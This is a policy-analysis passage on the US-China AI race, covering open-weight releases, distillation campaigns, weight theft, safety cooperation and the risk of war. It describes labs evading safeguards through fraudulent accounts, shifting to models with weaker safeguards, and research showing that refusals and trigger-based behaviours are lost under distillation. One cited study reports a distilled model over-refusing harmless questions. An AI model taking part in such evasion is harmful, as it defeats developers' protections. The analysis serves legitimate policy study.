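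Researchers still move from American AI companies to Chinese ones. In December 2025 the Chinese company Tencent made Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, its chief AI scientist. But China depends less on such moves than it once did. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had studied and worked only in China.

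A researcher who has run safety tests at one lab will know how to run them at another, but the new employer decides whether to spend time on them.

### Open-weight models

Publishing a model's weights transfers its capabilities faster and more completely than any other method. After Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, anyone with enough computing power could run the model and use all of its capabilities.

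A developer can't take back an open model once people have downloaded it, whereas Anthropic was able to withdraw two closed models in June 2026 by switching off access to them. The downloaded copies still work if the developer deletes the model from its website, and their owners can pass them on. A licence restrains only people who are willing to obey it. If the developer later finds a dangerous flaw, it can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone use it.

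Many safeguards also don't transfer with a model's weights. The filters and account bans that protect a closed model operate on the company's servers. A model's trained habit of refusing harmful requests is in the weights, but anyone who has them can weaken or remove it with further training, for a tiny fraction of what the original training cost. Anthropic raises this problem about Chinese models, but it applies equally to American ones such as Amazon's Ergo. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data, as Moonshot did with cyberattacks, is harder to undo.

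Open weights help safety research too, since outsiders can examine and alter a model without asking its developer. American companies also gain from Chinese releases. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models.

### How long defenders have

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking by about six or seven months. When a closed model with a new hacking ability is released, defenders therefore have roughly that long before anyone can download a model that matches it.

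Ordinary delays take up much of that time. Suppose a developer needs one month to choose trusted defenders and give them access, the defenders need three months to find and repair the flaws, and users take two more months to install the repairs. If the lag is six and a half months, the repairs are installed two weeks before the open model appears, but if it is four months, attackers get the model two months before the repairs are installed. A developer can gain time by giving defenders access before the public release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

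Defences against disease take longer. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which were developed extraordinarily fast, received emergency approval about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. A lag of six or seven months would be too short for that, and before an attack nobody would know which disease to prepare for. So the slower defences, including mask stockpiles and DNA order screening, need to be ready before any closed model reaches the dangerous level.

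### The distillation dispute

Distillation works best when the answers collected from the stronger model include the reasoning that led to them. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents that mention the practice. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used them to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

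American labs routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling someone else's model without permission. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. In February, it accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get around this restriction (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). The company's September report covered more labs and gave much higher figures. The table counts exchanges, each consisting of a request and Claude's reply.

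| Company | Reported in February 2026 | Reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Accused, but no count |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu AI | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days |

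Distillation can start within a day of a model's release. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and kept exchanges for training.

Other American organizations have made similar accusations. OpenAI told a House of Representatives committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. In September it accused Moonshot of widespread distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). The same month, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency named six Chinese companies in a joint warning. The agencies said the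 companies had extracted billions of tokens (fragments of words) since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness (Defense One, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*).

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), its spokesperson said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Chinese officials had been a little more flexible in private talks in Chengdu in July. AsiaOne reported that they told American officials they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitment.

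The ministry is right that the technique is normal, but that doesn't answer the complaint about fake accounts and stolen payment cards. American companies that build on Chinese open models are using weights the Chinese developers chose to publish.

It is much less clear how much of China's progress distillation explains. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. In July, after American officials had accused Moonshot of copying to build Kimi K3, researchers pointed to a lack of evidence, and some praised the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). If Anthropic identified the accounts correctly, its later figures show that Moonshot collected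 a lot of material, but not how much better Kimi became as a result.

A rough calculation suggests that Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contain far too little text to replace pretraining, but more than enough for the later stages in which a model learns to reason and to work as an agent. If each exchange contained 1,000 tokens, the total would be 151 billion, or about 1% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek pretrained V3. Long programming sessions could make the true figure several times higher, but still far short of what pretraining requires. Chinese labs would also still need chips and a good model of their own to start from.

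Better defences against distillation may show whether it is the main cause of China's progress. In April the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, suggested that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up as American labs got better at blocking the practice, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If distillation is the main cause, Chinese labs should fall behind as the blocks improve.

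Weak safeguards at one American lab can undermine stronger ones at another. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to distil hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable. According to Anthropic, Fable's safeguards foiled the attempt, so Zhipu's staff turned to Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 and another American lab's best model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. GLM-5.3 was the open model that could later build complete attacks without human help.

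### Whether a distilled model keeps the original's safeguards

Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards do not transfer when another lab distils it. It also says its research found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biology or hacking even if the copied exchanges hardly mention those subjects. Distillation does not copy Anthropic's filters and account checks. Several studies from 2026 tested whether the habit of refusing is also lost, but they used mostly small open models, and none tested the accused labs' products.

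In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues distilled larger Llama, Gemma and Qwen models into smaller ones that already refused most harmful requests. The training material was harmless, yet the small models became less safe on most tests. The small Gemma model's compliance with harmful requests rose from 16% to 51% on one test, and the small Llama model's rose from 12% to 40% on another.

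In Gemma's case, the extra training itself seems to have done the damage, because compliance rose to 53% when Budathoki and colleagues trained the model on the same material without a teacher. The format of the material also mattered. Distillation raised Gemma's compliance only to 19% when they left out the special markers that label the parts of a conversation. A lab that trains carefully could therefore limit the damage.

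Deliberately training a model to copy another model's refusals can also fail. The 2026 paper *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* describes student models trained on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini. Jailbreaks worked on o1-mini only 3.1% of the time, but the students became easier to jailbreak than they were before training. One proposed explanation is that a student learns the wording of a refusal without the reasoning that produced it.

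*Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) reports that safety transferred better when the teacher model had learned safe behaviour during pretraining and guided the student model on the student's own answers. When students instead imitated the teacher's finished answers, attacks on them succeeded only 0.31% of the time at first, but 15.47% of the time after further training. Safety also transferred less well between models from different families. An outside lab that collects Claude's answers faces both disadvantages, because it has only finished answers and its model belongs to a different family.

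Abilities seem to survive copying better than narrow rules of behaviour. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) describes experiments in which teacher models almost perfectly followed a hidden rule to refuse whenever a certain trigger appeared, but student models trained on their text inherited little of this behaviour. The same kind of training did pass on ability on standard tests, even when the text was only number sequences. Refusing harmful requests is much more common than obeying a planted trigger, so these results are at most suggestive about whether such refusals survive copying.

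Distillation can improve some behaviors and worsen others. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), a distilled model leaked private information in about 50% of one set of attacks, compared with 97% for an ordinary version. But it also refused 32% of harmless moral questions, up from 0.5%.

Anthropic's unqualified statement is therefore too strong, though it is a reasonable assumption about a model whose developer copied abilities and did nothing else. A developer can add safety training afterwards and can choose what to copy. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write politically acceptable answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to avoid those subjects.

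### Theft of weights

A thief who copied a closed model's weights would get all its abilities at once. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which an ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second can transmit in a little over two hours. The thief would still need chips to run the model.

The best-documented theft of AI secrets for Chinese companies involved files describing Google's chips and the software that links them into a supercomputer, not model weights. The Justice Department indicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in 2024, and a jury convicted him in January 2026.

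In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the model's weights on a public forum. In 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, listed 38 ways to steal a lab's model weights, from bribing staff to breaking into the building.

A secret theft of a model would be worse for defenders than an open release. When a company publishes a model, defenders know their time to prepare has ended. A government that stole one would have strong reason to hide the theft, so defenders might not know that their time had run out.

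### Shared statements and actual practice

Leading scientists in China and the West agree on many of the dangers of AI. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought them together since October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including improving itself without human approval and helping to design weapons of mass destruction. The Singapore Consensus of May 2025 came from a meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries, including researchers from American labs and Chinese universities. It sets out research priorities for assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release.

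These statements are good evidence of shared knowledge. They don't oblige any lab to test a model, postpone a release or spend money on security, and they provide no inspectors. Jake Sullivan calls unofficial talks of this kind valuable but insists that nothing can replace direct contact between the governments.

Seventeen companies signed voluntary safety commitments organised by a Chinese state think tank in 2024. At a summit in Seoul that year, Zhipu joined Western companies in promising to publish a safety framework. In December 2025, METR counted 12 published frameworks, none from a Chinese company. Anthropic says that by 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results, and that none had published results on chemical, biological or nuclear dangers. Chinese labs may do more testing than they publish, but there is little sign that safety practices have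 spread as widely as the ideas behind them.

Labs can learn about a safety method without adopting it, most likely because using it would slow them down. An engineer can read a paper in an afternoon, but thorough testing occupies skilled people for weeks, and the delay may lose customers. Tight security also slows down a lab's own researchers. Reporting an accident has a different drawback. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du explain in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) that a report makes everyone else safer, but the company that publishes it takes the blame and may reveal a weakness to attackers.

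News of an accident spreads quickly once somebody reports it. China's national guidance covered a case like the Hugging Face break-in less than two months after OpenAI disclosed it.

### What rivals can share without giving away capability

In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. Bucknall and colleagues say this was possible because both countries wanted to avoid an accident, and because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

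To see which AI safety work has the same property, they ask whether cooperation in each area could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a hidden weakness in shared software.

| Area | What the countries could share | What could go wrong | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to confirm a claim, such as how much compute a training run used | Inspectors learn about chips and security systems | Well suited |
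| Protocols | Written good practice, such as a common definition of an AI incident | A country bends the standards to favour its own companies | Well suited |
| Infrastructure | Testing software or a joint research data centre | A partner uses it to build stronger models | Harder |
| Evaluation | Tests of what models can do | Techniques for bringing out a model's full ability also improve it | Harder |

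Verification is well suited to cooperation between rivals because it can be limited to confirming what a country has already declared. The tools could still contain hidden weaknesses, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing them in the open and paying people who find faults. Protocols are also suitable because they mostly consist of what both sides already know.

Sharing evaluation methods is riskier because a good tester tries to find the most that a model can do. Telling a model to "think step by step" began as a way to get better answers on tests, and developers later built it into their products. Tests for hacking or weapons may also reveal secrets about a country's defences. Tests for bias or false statements carry little of this danger, and the same is true of general software for running tests, such as the British government's Inspect.

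The 2025 analysis covers only the risks of cooperation, not its benefits. Some of the most useful work is among the hardest to share. A detailed test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon would be valuable to every lab, but it could also guide someone who wanted to build such a model. Protocols are easy to share, but a lab that receives one must still pay for the work it describes.

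### Which parts of safety have high transfer

Published training methods that also make a model more useful spread easily across borders, and general testing software and knowledge of what has gone wrong elsewhere spread fairly easily. Practices that take time or reduce secrecy spread poorly, including long tests before release, delays, tight security and prompt reports of accidents. Safeguards built into a particular product spread least, since a rival can copy the product's abilities without them.

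The overall value of *t* depends on how much methods and costly practice each contribute to safety. Suppose Chinese developers adopt 80% of an improvement that comes from methods but only 10% of one that comes from costly practice. In the earlier example, American developers cut their risk from 10% to 1%, and the risk from Chinese developers started at 20%.

| Share of the American improvement that comes from methods | Overall *t* | Chinese risk afterwards | Chance of a catastrophe |
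|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 38% | 13.2% | 14.0% |
| 10% | 17% | 16.9% | 17.8% |

With no transfer, the chance of a catastrophe would be 20.8%, but this figure is based on invented inputs, and nobody has measured the real shares. Safety methods probably account for the smaller share at present, because METR credited the low risk from Anthropic's models mainly to their limited abilities, not to alignment training.

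Labs can raise *t* by making precautions easier to take. If an American lab found a way to do a month's testing in a day and published it, its Chinese competitors would have far less reason to skip the tests.

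## How the rivalry could lead to war

Better safety methods would do little to prevent a war between the United States and China, however widely they spread. One government might attack because it feared what the other was about to gain, even if every AI system worked as intended. To add this danger to the two-number model, let *w* be the chance that the rivalry leads to a catastrophic war. If it is independent of the other risks, the formula becomes

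*P* = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *w*)

In the earlier example, where Chinese developers adopted half of an American safety improvement, *P* was 11.9%. Adding an invented 5% for *w* raises it to 16.3%. If AI in both countries were perfectly safe, *P* would still be 5%.

A nuclear war could be a global catastrophe, unlike a few cyberattacks or an exchange of missiles at sea. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung describe several ways the rivalry could lead to one. Faster weapons, automated advice and doubts about who is stronger could each turn a crisis over something other than AI into a war. Fear that a rival will soon gain a decisive advantage could start a war even without such a crisis.

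### Less time to decide

In May 2010 automated trading helped send American share prices down by about 9% and back up within about half an hour. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, warns of a military equivalent, a "flash war". One side's system might mistake an exercise for an attack and respond within seconds. The other side's system would then respond in turn, and both countries could have casualties before either leader knew what had happened.

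Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the same volume, assumes that wars do not start by accident and considers the historical evidence for this strong. Leaders have usually had a chance to stop after the first shots, but they may have less time to do so in future. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) estimates that leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to check a warning of nuclear attack and choose a response. New gliding missiles, which use AI to steer around defences and sensors, could cut this to less than 10 minutes.

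During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first few days and later dropped them. If they had needed to decide within a few minutes, they might have acted on one.

### AI near nuclear command

In a study by King's College London, language models playing national leaders used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. The AI Frontiers commentary gives several reasons why no government is likely to let a model decide whether to launch. There are no past nuclear wars between two nuclear-armed countries to train it on, an enemy might trick it with false data, and leaders don't give up their most important decision. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, Xi Jinping, can order a launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions,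 although the most secret projects probably wouldn't appear in published requests.

Rendall and colleagues are less confident that every nuclear power would keep humans in charge. They point to the Soviet "dead hand", a partly automated system meant to ensure retaliation even if a first strike killed the country's leaders. A weaker country that feared such a strike would have the most reason to build something similar.

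In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi stated that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. Their statement is a political commitment, not a treaty, and includes no way to check compliance. In June 2026, AI Frontiers still counted it among the barriers to automated launch, along with a US law for the 2025 fiscal year that calls for keeping a human in the loop. In Washington in September 2026, Xi called for human control of AI, which was consistent with the 2024 statement but much less specific.

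The statement probably changed little, since neither leader is likely to have wanted a machine to make the decision. It also leaves out the systems used to detect an attack. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite warning system registered sunlight on clouds as five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that the alarm was false. An officer who had learned to trust a usually excellent AI system might not overrule it, and if a launch followed, a human would still have made the decision.

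### Not knowing who is stronger

Two countries are more likely to fight if both expect to win, and AI capability is much harder to compare than numbers of missiles. Even for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model that anyone could download, the company's and the US government's estimates of its capability differed by about six months. Estimates of secret military systems are likely to be worse.

Hacking adds to the risk of war. A government might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had broken into its communications. The rival couldn't reveal the break-in to frighten the government into backing down, because the government could then repair the damage. Both sides might then go to war expecting to win.

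James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, thinks hacking could also make leaders more cautious. In his chapter of the Perry World House volume, he argues that a general who can't be sure his own systems are free of intruders will have less confidence in any complicated attack. This effect depends on both sides having similar abilities. If one side could remove intruders from its own networks while disabling the other's, it would have more reason to attack.

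### Why the loser might strike first

The usual case for racing to superintelligence assumes that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) provisionally accept this assumption and argue that it also gives the losing country a reason to launch a preventive attack, to stop its rival from becoming stronger.

1. The United States and China are safe from each other's armies mainly because each could retaliate with nuclear weapons.
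2. For its advantage to be decisive, a superintelligence would have to remove the rival's ability to retaliate.
3. The country that was behind would therefore see the leader's project as a threat to its survival.
4. It would have to act before the project succeeded, because afterwards it would be helpless.
5. It might choose a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, hoping that the leader would not start a nuclear war in response.

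Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the leading country could avoid war. Its rival might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then it wouldn't be racing. The leading country might hide the project, but its electricity use, supply chains and recruitment would probably reveal it. Or the rival might expect to win the race, but that would require a contest so close that neither side had time for safety.

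A country that is behind in AI could steal the leader's technology instead of attacking the leader. When American labs protect their model weights, they keep them from criminals and hostile governments, but they also close off a way for China to catch up without violence.

### Whether the argument holds

Katzke and Futerman are right that a more decisive advantage for the winner gives the loser a stronger motive to attack. Whether that motive is strong enough to lead to an attack depends on how likely the attack is to work and how likely it is to start a nuclear war.

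Let *d* be the chance that the rival's project would leave a country at its mercy. Let *s* be the share of that danger that an attack would remove, and *n* the chance that the attack would lead to nuclear war. If being at the rival's mercy is as bad as nuclear war, and the losses add up, attacking makes sense only if

*n* < *d* × *s*

If nuclear war is three times as bad, the limit is a third as high. These percentages are invented.

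| Situation | *d* | *s* | Limit on *n* if both are equally bad | Limit if nuclear war is three times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival is about to succeed, and one attack could stop it | 90% | 80% | 72% | 24% |
| Success is uncertain, and an attack would be a serious setback | 50% | 40% | 20% | 6.7% |
| The same, but the rival could soon rebuild | 50% | 10% | 5% | 1.7% |
| The danger is distant and speculative | 10% | 40% | 4% | 1.3% |

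The argument for attacking is strong in the first row and weak in the last two, which are closer to conditions in 2026. Nobody knows whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. American companies have many data centres and can keep copies of their models in several places, so an attack would probably delay them but not stop them. The United States would also still have its nuclear weapons when deciding how to respond.

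Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which players who had fallen behind regularly turned to military conflict. This is weak evidence because the players did not risk the losses of a real war.

Mueller suggests that China might be content to follow American labs closely, copy their discoveries, and try to put the technology to better use. If so, China may not want to stop American progress, because an attack would destroy the research it hoped to copy.

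The leader's stated plans for its advantage also affect *d*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is most plausible when a country can't credibly promise not to use its AI to dominate others. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A Chinese official who read that would probably raise their estimate of *d*.

A lead of a year or two might let American labs take more care, but it would also give China less hope of winning. Policies that lengthen the lead could therefore lower *a* and raise *w*. With a gap of only three to eight months, China can still hope to catch up peacefully.

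### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

Fearon rejects the assumption that superintelligence would be decisive, at least against a nuclear power with well-protected weapons. To escape retaliation, the attacker would have to destroy all those weapons first or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried stores, and destroy them at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole attack. China has roughly 600 warheads. If an attacker had to destroy each one separately, with a 99.9% chance of success each time, it would have about a 55% chance of destroying them all. The defender could make the task harder by using decoys or moving its weapons at random. Even a highly intelligent AI could not predict random movements without detailed information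 about how they were generated.

A perfect missile shield would not be enough either, because bombs can arrive in other ways. Fearon mentions smuggling and underwater drones, and notes that Russia has already developed a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. He also points to North Korea, whose nuclear weapons protect it from invasion even though its economy is tiny compared with those of its enemies. Likewise, an AI boom that made the United States much richer would not make it safe to invade China.

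If Fearon is right, the main arguments for racing and for striking first are both much weaker, because both depend on the advantage being decisive. Rendall and colleagues reply that people may be no better at guessing what a superintelligence could do than gorillas are at guessing how humans might defeat them. This comparison is a good reason not to be certain, but it doesn't show how a superintelligence could overcome Fearon's countermeasures.

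Deterrence could also become more dangerous without failing. A country that doubted that its weapons would survive a first strike might build more of them, hide them abroad or prepare to launch them sooner. In a crisis, it might fire them for fear of losing them, even if that fear was mistaken. Fearon accepts that AI could bring new arms races and riskier nuclear arrangements, though he thinks a planned first strike is unlikely.

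### How likely a preventive attack is

In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low. They find that a country is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on artificial general intelligence (AGI) than to stop a rival from getting one.

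This finding makes sense because a country that already had AGI would know that it worked, and might have new weapons to attack with. A country trying to prevent a monopoly would have to risk nuclear war over a system that did not yet exist. If the finding is right, the most dangerous period could come after the United States had won the race and had to decide whether to let China catch up, although most discussion of preventive attack concentrates on the loser.

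History also gives some reason to expect restraint. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before it could build a bomb. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb the next month. Because China did not yet have nuclear weapons, attacking it then would have been much less risky than attacking China or the United States today.

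Governments have taken greater risks when they thought the danger was close and visible, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. Rendall and colleagues think leaders currently tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes preventive war less likely. Leaders would be more likely to risk one if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly. Anthropic's Jack Clark discussed the resulting dilemma in his newsletter Import AI, which is that leaders need to understand how powerful AI could become, but may have more reason to attack if they do.

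### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Some people hope that the threat of sabotage could prevent a race. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which no country makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI because it knows its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side could start a nuclear war without being destroyed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are not advocating attacks.

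The sabotage could start small and escalate. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists cyberattacks, model poisoning (secretly corrupting a model so that it works badly) and, in extreme cases, the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. Each country would have to watch the other closely enough to know when to act. Satellites can find large data centres and estimate their electricity use, but learning what a company is training inside one would probably take spies or hackers.

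Stuxnet is one precedent for sabotaging a rival's technology program. This computer worm, which the United States and Israel are widely believed to have made, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010. The sabotage delayed Iran's nuclear program but did not settle the dispute. Iran replaced the centrifuges and continued the program, and by 2026 the United States and Israel were both at war with Iran.

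The idea faces several objections.

- **Nobody has agreed what would trigger an attack.** American labs already use AI to help develop better AI. China might consider this the start of a bid for dominance, while the labs considered it ordinary work. An explicit red line would help, but Mueller points out that rivals could then safely go right up to it.
- **The decisive step may be hard to see.** It might be a better algorithm and not a new data centre. Supporters can reply that thousands of people work at the leading labs, so a rival would probably hear about a breakthrough, though perhaps too late.
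- **Sabotage may not work for long.** Companies can restore a model from a backup or move their work elsewhere. A delay may be enough if the attacker can repeat it, but each attack brings another risk of war.
- **The loser might welcome an exchange.** In a nuclear war both sides would lose almost everything. If China and the United States destroyed each other's largest data centres, the United States would lose more, because it has about seven times as much AI compute. Mueller compares this to trading a rook for an opponent's queen. To deter China, the United States would have to threaten something worse than retaliation in kind, which could lead to a wider war.
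- **The victim may not know who did it.** A government that expects to escape blame is hard to deter. The attacks that are easiest to hide, however, also tend to do the least damage.

The unequal losses raised as an objection also make the threat more believable, because a country that is losing has good reason to carry it out. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses a one-time game between the United States and China in which sabotage is the best choice for both. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds shared dangers such as misuse and misalignment.

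If the threat worked, it would lower *a* and *b* by discouraging the most reckless projects, but it would also raise *w*, because its success depends on two nuclear powers being ready to attack each other. Sabotage might also cause an accident if it damaged the systems a lab used to monitor a dangerous model.

Some critics would therefore rely less on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends restraint and assurance on both sides. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) says the United States should make its AI industry harder to disable and prepare to counter an enemy's new weapons, whoever gets AGI first. These defences reduce *s*, making an attack less tempting without requiring anyone to trust a rival.

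### Taiwan

A preventive attack could target Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, rather than American or Chinese territory. China claims the island, and the United States arms it but has deliberately left unclear whether it would fight to defend it. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to become a war.

Export controls reduce what China would lose by blockading Taiwan. China can't legally buy many of the best chips that TSMC makes for Nvidia, and American labs depend on those chips. In a blockade, the United States would keep the chips it already had but would struggle to get more, while Huawei could still get chips from factories on the mainland. Chinese officials who feared an American superintelligence might therefore see a blockade as a way to slow its development without attacking American soil.

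China would gain less from capturing Taiwan's chip factories than from halting their production. The factories depend on ASML's machines, foreign materials and thousands of skilled engineers, and either side might damage the plants in the fighting. China's own electronics industry also buys large numbers of less advanced chips from Taiwan, so a blockade would be expensive for Beijing as well. New factories in the United States reduce American dependence on Taiwan's but can't yet replace them.

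China's claim to Taiwan is decades older than the AI race. A war over the island could begin for reasons unrelated to AI, but AI could still affect how it went. Fearon thinks better targeting might help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack, though he expects improved surveillance and firepower to favour defenders overall, since invaders have to cross open ground or water. Mueller says that once a war had begun, China or the United States might attack the other's data centres to weaken it or force it to give in.

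## What the two governments could agree on and check

An agreement could lower both American and Chinese risk, which neither country can do alone. In the earlier example, cutting American risk alone by 90% leaves the chance of a catastrophe, *P*, at 20.8%, but making the same cut in both countries lowers it to about 3%. An agreement might also lower *w*, the chance of war, because a government that knew what its rival was building would have less reason to attack out of fear.

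Each country would do best if it secretly broke the agreement while the other kept it. How serious this problem is depends on how likely each country is to catch the other cheating in time.

### How much detection is enough

Gan (2026) works through an example in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a companion to Gan's paper on racing labs. Here the players are two countries that have agreed to pause, and each either keeps the agreement or secretly goes on making its AI more capable.

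| | The rival pauses | The rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **The country pauses** | 2.5 for each | 0.6 for the country, 3.2 for the rival |
| **The country advances** | 3.2 for the country, 0.6 for the rival | 1.0 for each |

The payoffs come from assumed values. Survival is worth 1 to a country, and control of the most powerful AI is worth another 4, which the two countries split equally unless one gets ahead and takes it all. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. When both pause, each country therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. A country that cheats by advancing while the other pauses gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

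With no monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries advance and get 1.0, though both would prefer 2.5.

Monitoring changes this because a country that catches its rival cheating can restart its own programme. The rival then gets only the 1.0 from an open race. The threat to restart is believable because the cheated country also gets 1.0 by racing, but only 0.6 by waiting. If *p* is the chance of catching the rival in time, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*p*.

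| Chance of catching a cheat in time | Value of cheating | Value of keeping the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 32% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 2.5 |

If the monitors catch more than 32% of cheats, keeping the agreement is the better choice. The threshold is this low because cheating risks a good agreement for a fairly small extra gain. If a successful secret advance were worth 5 instead of 3.2, the monitors would need to catch more than 62% of cheats. The result depends on how decisive each government thinks a secret lead would be. Gan says no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control.

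A monitoring system just good enough to deter cheating would still miss 68% of any cheating. Few governments would rely on such a system for their security, but better monitoring costs more. In this example, each country gains 1.5 from the agreement (2.5 minus 1.0), which is enough to pay for at most about a 49% chance of detection at the price Gan assumes. The countries would therefore refuse to pay for a system that detected 90% of cheating.

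Good monitoring also doesn't guarantee cooperation. A country that is sure its rival will cheat still does better by racing, since it gets a payoff of 1.0 immediately instead of hoping to detect the cheating in time. Each government needs some reason to expect the other to comply, as the builders of the sea wall did.

### What the governments have agreed so far

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology, and the two sides issued no joint statement. The next formal dialogue came more than two years later. In between, the two presidents made their 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, and officials discussed distillation in Chengdu in July 2026.

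On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026). The US excluded chip export controls from the proposal, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's commerce ministry later called the meeting the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

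Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington, where he and President Trump approved a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the White House described them in almost the same words, except for the dialogue's name. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House calls it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, so the American name doesn't mean that the talks are limited to systems far more capable than people.

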